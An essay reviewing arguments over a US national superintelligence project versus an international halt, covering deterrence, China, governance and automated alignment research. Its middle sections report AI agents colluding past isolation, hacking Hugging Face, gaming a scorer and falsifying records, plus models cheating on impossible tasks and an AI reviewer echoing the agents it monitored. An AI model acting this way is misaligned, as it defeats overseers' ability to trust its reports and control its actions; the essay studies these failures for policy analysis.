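Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that neither Washington nor Beijing will accept serious limits until it takes superintelligence seriously, and by then each will also see how much winning is worth and fear falling even a few months behind. Each will then be strongly tempted to break out of a treaty and race for superintelligence. Because each knows the other is tempted too, even a government that would rather keep its word has a reason to break it first.

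He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each. If one had secretly built 200 extra warheads, the other could still have destroyed it, so the cheater would have gained almost nothing. If both had disarmed completely, the same 200 warheads would have let the cheater dictate terms. The advantage from cheating therefore grows as arsenals approach zero. Rapid technological change also increases this advantage, since a crash program can overtake everyone else before they respond. A halt on superintelligence has both problems, because nobody would have a superintelligence to deter cheaters and the technology could advance very quickly.

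The argument applies to any government that expects to control what it builds, so a halt could fail because a single capable government wrongly thought it had solved alignment. The argument also assumes that a lead of months would be decisive and that a cheater could get far enough before anyone could stop it. Harris and Harris found a reason to doubt that a cheater could get that far. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project from China because it would use so much electricity. A secret Chinese project of the same size would be hard to hide for the same reason.

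The assumption that falling a few months behind means permanent defeat makes a treaty fragile, but it also makes Aschenbrenner's own plan more likely to start a war. It gives the country in second place a strong reason to attack the leader's data centers. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, warning that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous".

Harris and Harris distrust a treaty because they expect China and Russia to cheat on anything they sign. None of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with either country seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles and China's refusal to discuss its growing arsenal. They would consider an agreement that required no trust because tamper-proof monitors built into AI chips enforced it. In 2025, however, they thought this technology was years away, and they wanted a national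 project to help develop it.

### What a lead would buy

A bigger lead would also give the United States more time for safety. *IV. The Project* describes the kind of decision its leaders might face. Some measurements of whether the newest system is aligned look ambiguous, and a three-month delay before the next training run would give researchers time to investigate. Then the leaders receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The delay would use up only an eighth of a two-year lead, but if the lead is two months, it would put China in front, and the leaders will be under enormous pressure to carry on and hope for the best.

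Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might need to wait as long as six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or divert a large share of its computing power to alignment research. He calls this "cashing in" part of the country's lead. Someone has to be able to make that decision, and no company can while several American companies are racing each other, because one that pauses loses its place to another. Merging the laboratories would solve that problem, and I think this is the best safety argument for The Project.

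The United States may not be able to delay for two years without losing its lead over China. MIRI estimated that China could catch up in about six months, in which case a six-month delay would use up the whole lead. Even a two-year lead would help only if solving alignment takes about that long, so someone who expects it to take decades will see little difference between a two-year lead and a six-month one.

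A project with a comfortable lead might also choose not to use it to slow down for safety, since its staff and budget would exist to win. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but suggests ways to make such a project able to stop. Her proposals are more specific than anything in Aschenbrenner's essays. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Researchers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Project leaders would also keep the option of abandoning the race if alignment looked too hard.

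### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty but wants to offer China an agreement once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. China would then have little to gain by racing, and the United States would want to avoid a standoff or a last-minute attack on its data centers. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime.

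Other countries, including some that are not democracies, would get a similar offer. The United States would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them, and they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on technology with military uses. Aschenbrenner bases this offer on nuclear history, when the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power in exchange for their promise not to build bombs, and backed the bargain with its military strength. He calls this approach the only one that anyone has shown to work.

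The history supports his plan less than he suggests. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons and the two superpowers could destroy each other. The treaty is a precedent for rivals of similar strength restraining everyone else, but a weak one for a losing superpower accepting the winner's terms.

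An American promise to China would also be hard to time. Before an American victory is certain, China may still hope to win or to sabotage the leader. Afterward, China would have to trust a country strong enough to break the promise without consequences, and the next president might not feel bound by it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan from the start how to use its advantage without violence, without taking away adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and thinks it may prove impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

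### From essay to policy

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Rebecca Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Neither the recommendation nor Wright's remark settled who would run such a program or how it would treat the existing companies.

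Harris and Harris supplied many of the missing details in April 2025. Their plan begins with slowing China down, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, and faster American progress alone may not create enough of a lead. They blacked out most of the methods, but say offensive operations against rival projects must be part of the plan from the first day. The project would then secure American research against theft. It would push toward superintelligence only after that, since any earlier progress would help China as much as the United States. They admit the plan could lead to escalation, but reply that an American company approaching superintelligence would provoke sabotage anyway.

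Harris and Harris thought the Department of Energy was the most likely owner of the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could run the project day to day. The department would therefore supervise the project, including its security, control and chain of command, while the laboratories did the technical work. The project would cost significantly more per year than the roughly $300 billion that the big cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, which was itself almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris suggested that private investors keep paying for better models and earn profits from those that are safe to sell. The government would pay for the security and oversight that investors have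 little reason to fund.

Their plan is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's in one respect. They want better intelligence on Chinese progress partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed unlikely that anyone could control it.

No national AGI project exists as of December 2026. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Lutz, 2026, *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*), which would be unexpected if the government were about to absorb the company. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is different. The order directed the Energy Department to connect supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI-assisted research. It did not merge the AI companies or make superintelligence the goal.

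The government has mostly tried to buy access to AI. The White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI, according to a May 2026 report that OpenAI cites in a letter proposing a reserve of "strategic compute" similar to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The government came closer to coercion earlier that year, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned during a contract dispute with Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the act lets the government compel companies to accept defense contracts. Read literally, it might also let the government claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute how far it reaches.

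In other respects policy has moved away from Aschenbrenner's advice. He had warned against building the largest clusters in the Gulf, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his predictions, notes that the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to Emirati and Saudi companies in November 2025. Not everyone who wants government control wants a race. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership on the grounds that commercial incentives have corrupted companies that promised to serve humanity. The treaty camp has made even less progress, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

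Aschenbrenner expected The Project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so his prediction has not failed yet. But he also hoped the government would start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to leave time to secure the laboratories and train officials. If his newest forecast is right, it is too late for the government to start that early.

Aschenbrenner made that forecast in a letter of 24 November 2026 to investors in his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. He expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. In 2024 he had expected it by 2030. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter after its bets on AI stocks, made with borrowed money, went wrong, though it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the government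 should build superintelligence. But the fund owns a stake in Anthropic, so Aschenbrenner now has a large financial interest in one of the companies he expected The Project to absorb.

### Who would control The Project

A government that alone controlled superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. Aschenbrenner replies that somebody will hold this power whether or not there is a national project. If the companies stay private, that person could be a chief executive, who might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on the Constitution, the courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. The US military is already strong enough to seize power, and these institutions have kept it from doing so. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, by contrast, collapsed the first time they were tested. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's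 top officials, and notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the original Manhattan Project.

This is a good argument for preferring the government to a chief executive. It gives less reason to trust the government itself, because the old safeguards depended on people. A president who wanted to seize power needed thousands of soldiers and officials to go along. Aschenbrenner himself argues that a Chinese dictatorship could become permanent because robots don't refuse orders, and the same reasoning applies to robots under an American president.

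Harris and Harris take this problem more seriously. They write that the checks American democracy depends on "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". A political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and might use the AI to deceive or persuade the people meant to oversee the project. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, and forbidding anyone to consult a highly persuasive system alone. Overseers would speak directly to researchers, so that managers could not filter the information. These checks would have to be in place before the AI became powerful enough to corrupt the project. They concede that the checks would slow the project, and that secrecy would keep the group in charge small.

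Some advocates of a national AGI project take the nuclear chain of command as a starting point, but as Gibbons explains, an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Some members of Congress want to change this, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Copying the American system would give the president sole control of AGI, which would have far more uses than a missile.

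Aschenbrenner worries about this kind of outcome himself. In 2024 he called his defense of the existing chain of command "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century statesman who trusted long-established institutions. Burke predicted, nine years before Napoleon took power, that a military strongman would end the French Revolution. Lutz reports that Aschenbrenner still admires Burke and fears AI could lead to something similar.

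## Whether superintelligence could be controlled in time

The choice between racing and halting depends first on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence if a front-runner builds it within a few years, with perhaps months to spare for safety work. That probability depends as much on the deadline as on the technology, and even Bensinger was less pessimistic about superintelligence built many decades from now.

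Most published estimates measure slightly different risks. MIRI puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes, has suggested a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, but has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 10% to 25% are closer to Hinton's lower figure. Hinton's 10% covers every way the next 20 years might go, including slow progress and strict regulation, so the risk from a rushed project should be higher.

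In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls himself "a strong optimist" that alignment is solvable, though he gives no numerical estimate. He thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest danger from AI, and worries more about new weapons and destructive wars. But he says handling alignment during an intelligence explosion "sounds terrifying".

### Having AI align its successors

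Aschenbrenner had spent the previous year on alignment research at OpenAI, and he starts from a weakness in the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate what a model does, and training makes highly rated behavior more common. This fails when the raters can't judge the behavior. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, no human rater will know whether the code contains a hidden security hole.

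He expects developers to face this problem during an intelligence explosion, when AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Researchers would have little time to discover where their methods fail, and the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

His plan is therefore for people to first align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, which he compares to a bright high school student supervising someone with a PhD. Supervising true superintelligence directly would be more like a first grader supervising the PhD. Millions of copies of the aligned systems would then work out how to align the next, more capable ones.

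For the first stage he relies on several partial methods:

- AI assistants can help people check work, for instance by pointing to one suspicious line among a million.
- Developers can train a model to be honest on questions people can check, and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Aschenbrenner had helped test a version of this at OpenAI by having a small model supervise a larger one. It closed some of the gap between them, but not all.
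- Researchers can look inside a model for signs of lying, or read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He expects this written reasoning to disappear by the end of the intelligence explosion, because thinking in English is inefficient.
- Testers can plant flaws in a model deliberately and see whether safety training removes them.

In the second stage, the automated researchers take over most of the work, and people decide when to proceed. Aschenbrenner wants those people to have "extremely high confidence" in their methods before each tenfold step up. If the evidence is ambiguous, he thinks they should use part of the country's lead to work on safety. To limit the damage from mistakes, he would cut data centers off from the internet, monitor the systems constantly and remove dangerous biological knowledge from training. He concedes that a true superintelligence could probably get around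 almost any such defense.

The plan depends on managers stopping when they see warning signs. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that "we're counting way too much on luck here" and that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety.

### Too weak to help, or too capable to trust

Bensinger doubted that the helpers in this plan could exist. They would have to be limited enough to be safe and honest, yet smart enough to make major progress on alignment. He thought the range of capability that met both conditions was narrow, and perhaps empty with the methods developers were likely to have. Even if such a system existed, people would need to establish that it was honest and that its answers were right. He thought answers were particularly hard to check in alignment, though checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. On Aschenbrenner's schedule, people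 might have only weeks or months to establish both things.

MIRI also expects warning signs to become less reliable. If developers reject every model that shows dangerous patterns of thought during training, they may end up with models whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could fail even if the automated researchers had no hidden aims. Researchers can't safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. People make such judgments badly, so an AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to them. The remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are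 least likely to catch.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose five tests would each miss a misaligned system one time in ten. All five will miss it one time in 100,000 if their misses are independent, but they may all miss it one time in ten if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make shared mistakes more common, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. Later experiments expose this kind of mistake in most sciences, but alignment developers may not discover it until they have deployed the system.

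The best reply to the objection builds on the fact that some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of work. Some research only has to raise a score. Some is ordinary science, with experiments and predictions that other people can test. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, as they do with philosophy, where they have often failed to agree.

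A lot of alignment research is ordinary science. Carlsmith would automate that part first, then use the automated research to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments to test whether AI critics help people find errors, or when honesty learned from easy questions carries over to hard ones. He also expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If so, developers will probably have capable enough helpers for at least some time before a catastrophe. This is a good answer to the worry that a safe system would be too weak to help, but it doesn't show that the helpers would be safe.

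A comment under *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* argues that the objection also applies to the treaty advocates' own plan. If institutions could not check safety research properly even with plenty of time, a long pause would fail too, because somebody would still have to recognize the right answer at the end of it. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks checking is hopeless, but it is weaker against someone who thinks checking is merely slow, since a halt would leave more time for it than a race would.

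Carlsmith doesn't claim that automated alignment research will be finished in time if AI developers are racing. He calls a shortage of time or resources an extremely serious way for it to fail, says he has no fancy response to that problem, and thinks restraint in building more capable AI remains extremely important. So his argument, the best defense of this research, supports Aschenbrenner's method more than Aschenbrenner's schedule.

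### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

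ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and many worked together to fool the automated scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

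When the attack began, 533 agents were already established in the group, and more than 90% of them joined in. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they thought it would help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the stated aim of tampering was always to deceive the scorer, not people.

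The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the incident doesn't show that they were seeking power. About 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident therefore doesn't give someone who thought superintelligence would probably be controllable good reason to conclude that it won't be.

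However, the incident should reduce confidence in the part of Aschenbrenner's plan that uses AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Copies of a model that readily join one another in something they recognize as wrong would be poor at monitoring each other. A different model might monitor them better, but 5% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and some of those joined too.

Another part of Aschenbrenner's plan held up fairly well. He had predicted that serious misbehavior would be relatively easy to detect while models still wrote out their reasoning. The agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning and seemed to have little interest in hiding it there, so the investigators could learn their motives.

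But developers also have to act on what they detect. On July 4, unauthorized activity by agents caused an outage at OpenAI. The company paused some tests, worked on the weakness it had found and resumed them on July 7. By July 8 agents were communicating again, and by July 11 the attack on Hugging Face was well under way. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had imagined developers who catch a system misbehaving in a test, adjust their procedure a little and carry on without really understanding what happened.

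The investigation was itself a trial of AI-assisted oversight. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of them. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case its analysis didn't make clear that an agent had done something malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also say they couldn't have done the job in the time available without AI. The investigation illustrates the argument of Bowkis and colleagues well, even though it was research on past events, which is easier to check than a forecast about superintelligence.

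### How often models cheat

Hugging Face was the most dramatic case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two models released earlier in 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, when copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did alignment research. In most of those 39 attempts, the copies resubmitted the same work to try for a higher score by chance.

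The 45% and 2.4% figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models, tasks and detection methods, and the researchers in the last study could make honest progress. Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behavior gets worse as tasks get harder. That is a problem for a plan that might ask AI to prove within months that a superintelligence is safe. If no such proof is possible in that time, the automated researchers will be in much the same position as the agents on ExploitGym, and people will find it harder to tell that the task was impossible.

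These rates are also weak evidence of whether a model would try to seize power. A model that fakes a test result may have no long-term goals, though its unreliability is a good reason not to let it certify its successor.

### What automated researchers have achieved

AI can now do some alignment research well and cheaply. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, a problem Aschenbrenner had studied at OpenAI. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 23%. After five more days, the Claude copies reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

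Their best method also worked on mathematics, scoring 94%, but less well on coding, scoring 47%. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training systems, it made no statistically significant difference. Some of the AI researchers also found ways to get good answers without using the weak teacher, which defeated the purpose of the experiment, and Anthropic caught and disqualified those entries. Anthropic had also deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

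The August study by Chen and colleagues was broader. Their AI researchers tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again. For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved results on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The gains persisted when the team applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

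Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The AI systems beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

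The experiment closest to Aschenbrenner's plan used one Claude model to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety score and a perfect one. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released model, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, but it was optimizing for the test that produced both scores.

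These results should make people noticeably more optimistic about the first step of Carlsmith's proposal. Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner could only predict that AI would be useful for alignment research, and it now is. The 72% is also evidence that a developer's own training makes its models behave considerably better, at least on the test's ten problems.

The results are much less informative about work that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and point out that automated researchers have no target to work toward when a failure is new or rare. In a version of the paper with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further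 training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. Anthropic thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing good tests of them.

One successful handover from a model to a slightly better one is also a long way from superintelligence. If reaching it took ten handovers, each with an independent 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a method has to be extremely reliable before anyone can safely use it repeatedly.

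### What would change their minds

Aschenbrenner names some findings that should make a project stop and investigate. One possible red line is the point at which people can no longer follow a model's actual reasoning by reading what it writes. He also wants measurements of how honest models are and whether they have long-term goals. But he leaves open what evidence would justify the next big step, a question he calls one of the most important in the field. In his chapter on alignment, he gives reasons to delay, but none that would make him give up the race. Harris and Harris go further and would keep open the option of not building superintelligence.

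Carlsmith suggests that automated research could change this camp's view even if it fails to solve alignment. It might produce convincing evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in the time available, which would strengthen the case for stopping.

Better test scores would not persuade MIRI, because it expects many of the most important problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. Good tools for seeing inside models would not be enough either, because it thinks the prospects for a reliably aligned superintelligence would still be grim. MIRI accepts that safer ways of building AI probably exist in principle, and its treaty drafters suggest conditions for ending the halt. But those conditions include years of successful alignment research and an expert consensus, which could hardly come before 2028, when Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence.

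## What a lead is worth and how rivals would respond

Even if researchers could learn to control superintelligence in time, building it first would be worth the danger only if the winner gained a great deal and a hostile rival might otherwise win. Advocates of a national project think that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, and that China is racing to build it or soon will be.

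### What a decisive advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine what would have to be true for the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. Their discussion comes down to three conditions:

1. Military capability jumps suddenly, so that a rival slightly behind in AI is far behind in war.
2. The leader can defeat nuclear deterrence, meaning a rival's ability to answer an attack with nuclear weapons.
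3. No rival steals the technology or stops the project before the advantage exists.

The case for a sudden jump rests on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, as MIRI estimated in 2025. At twice the old pace of progress, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, which Aschenbrenner expects from automated researchers, it equals five years. The gap in capability can therefore grow much larger even if the lead is still six months.

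Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the gap would become large enough for the leader to dominate its rivals. In their example, an AI at capability level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Followers have several ways to keep up. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). Spies can also steal the model itself. AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level would stop the most capable governments, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four. They accept that an intelligence explosion might let the leader pull away despite all this, but argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI,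 in which case no state would have the advantage.

They also point to research on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead in AI would produce a military advantage within weeks. The coalition in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example had built its better tanks and aircraft before the fighting started. A superintelligence might design much better weapons in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to manufacture them in large numbers.

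### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

*Strategic Preemption* makes the argument for defeating deterrence in mathematical form. In a nuclear standoff, an attacker stands to gain V if a first strike disarms the enemy, which happens with probability π. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage D. The attacker pays a cost I either way, so attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

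V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The threshold rises with D, so fear of retaliation helps keep the peace. In the race to AGI that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes, D drops out of the calculation because the winner dominates everyone else completely, nobody can retaliate, and a state cannot make a catastrophe less likely by waiting. However, the model assumes complete domination, so it shows what would follow from a decisive advantage but is not evidence that one is possible.

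The political scientist James Fearon argues that a lead in AGI probably wouldn't let a country escape nuclear retaliation, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed virtually all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them at about the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%.

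The defender can easily make the problem harder by adding decoys, disconnecting control systems from outside networks, or choosing a plan by a private coin toss. Even a perfect missile shield might not help, because a bomb can be delivered in other ways. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon thinks a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear devices too. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defenses, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

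Deterrence also works when the defender is much weaker. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Likewise, a president with a 90% chance of disarming China would still face a 10% chance of losing American cities.

Fearon's argument is strong for AI that is moderately better than people. He admits he has no answer to a system that could manipulate the officers who control the weapons, and he doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that being hard to imagine doesn't make a threat improbable. They compare people guessing how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

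Some of Fearon's countermeasures would also take years to prepare, and China might not start early enough. But the leader would need time too, because it would have to build Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors and swarms of drones. It therefore looks unlikely to gain an advantage over a nuclear power within months of superintelligence, though gaining one after several years of undisturbed production is much more plausible.

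### Whether rivals would interfere

China would probably not leave an American project alone for that long. Harris and Harris found that the United States could not hide the project, and a rival that knew about it could steal the models, sabotage the data centers or bomb them.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that fear of falling behind would lead to war. Political leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a project, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.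 They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

China might attack even if Fearon is right that nobody can defeat nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival only has to believe the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage to have a reason to attack. The risk of war therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders come to share Aschenbrenner's beliefs about superintelligence, even if those beliefs are false and the United States would not gain the advantage.

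### What China seems to want

Arguments that China is racing often mix evidence of what its government wants with evidence of what it could do. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, quoted President Xi Jinping as telling the Politburo that April that China must "face up to the gap" in AI and seize the initiative (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The quoted remarks show that Xi wants China to lead in AI, but they don't mention superintelligence.

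At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how people can get along with thinking machines and stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions, according to the official transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026). *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he promoted open AI for developing countries and criticized American export controls, a day after China launched a rival AI body. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) describes his attendance as a sign that Beijing now treats AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

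Speeches like this are weak evidence about a race. A government might say that no country should monopolize AI because it had no interest in superintelligence, or because it was behind and secretly trying to catch up.

China's actions are more informative. Rendall and colleagues note that neither superpower shows the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers let anyone download many of the best models. Chhabra, who takes a much darker view of Beijing's aims, says that besides advancing the frontier, China wants to spread its AI around the world and use it in its factories, robots and armed forces. This strategy looks more like a plan to benefit from AI broadly than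 a bet on reaching superintelligence first.

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears falling behind. But they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Publishing models is also ambiguous evidence of whether a country is racing, since a country that is behind has less to lose by giving its models away.

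This evidence makes it unlikely that China had an all-out superintelligence program by 2025, though it can't rule out a secret one. It is less informative about 2027, because Aschenbrenner predicts what Beijing will do once it believes that superintelligence is close and decisive, and the strongest public evidence that AI research was accelerating appeared only in November 2026.

### What China could do

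China is strong in most of what a race would require, apart from chips. According to Chhabra, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. It keeps at least 80% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15% more. It trains far more scientists and engineers than the United States, and its manufacturing and defense industry is more than twice as large. That would matter a great deal if military power still depends on building things in large numbers.

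In late 2025 the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. At face value, that is a gap of several hundredfold in newly made computing power, although China could also buy, smuggle or rent some of the American chips. China can't legally obtain the Dutch machines used to make the most advanced chips. Chhabra was arguing for tighter chip controls, which would also protect his employer from competition, so he had a reason to stress how much they matter. Still, extra money doesn't help much if China's factories can't make enough chips, so this is a bigger problem for China than Aschenbrenner expected in 2024, when he thought a determined government could simply pay more for less efficient ones.

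Despite this, the best Chinese models in late 2026 are only months behind the strongest public American ones. Chhabra attributes the small gap partly to distillation. Comparing public models may understate the gap, because the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

### The November 2026 chip rule

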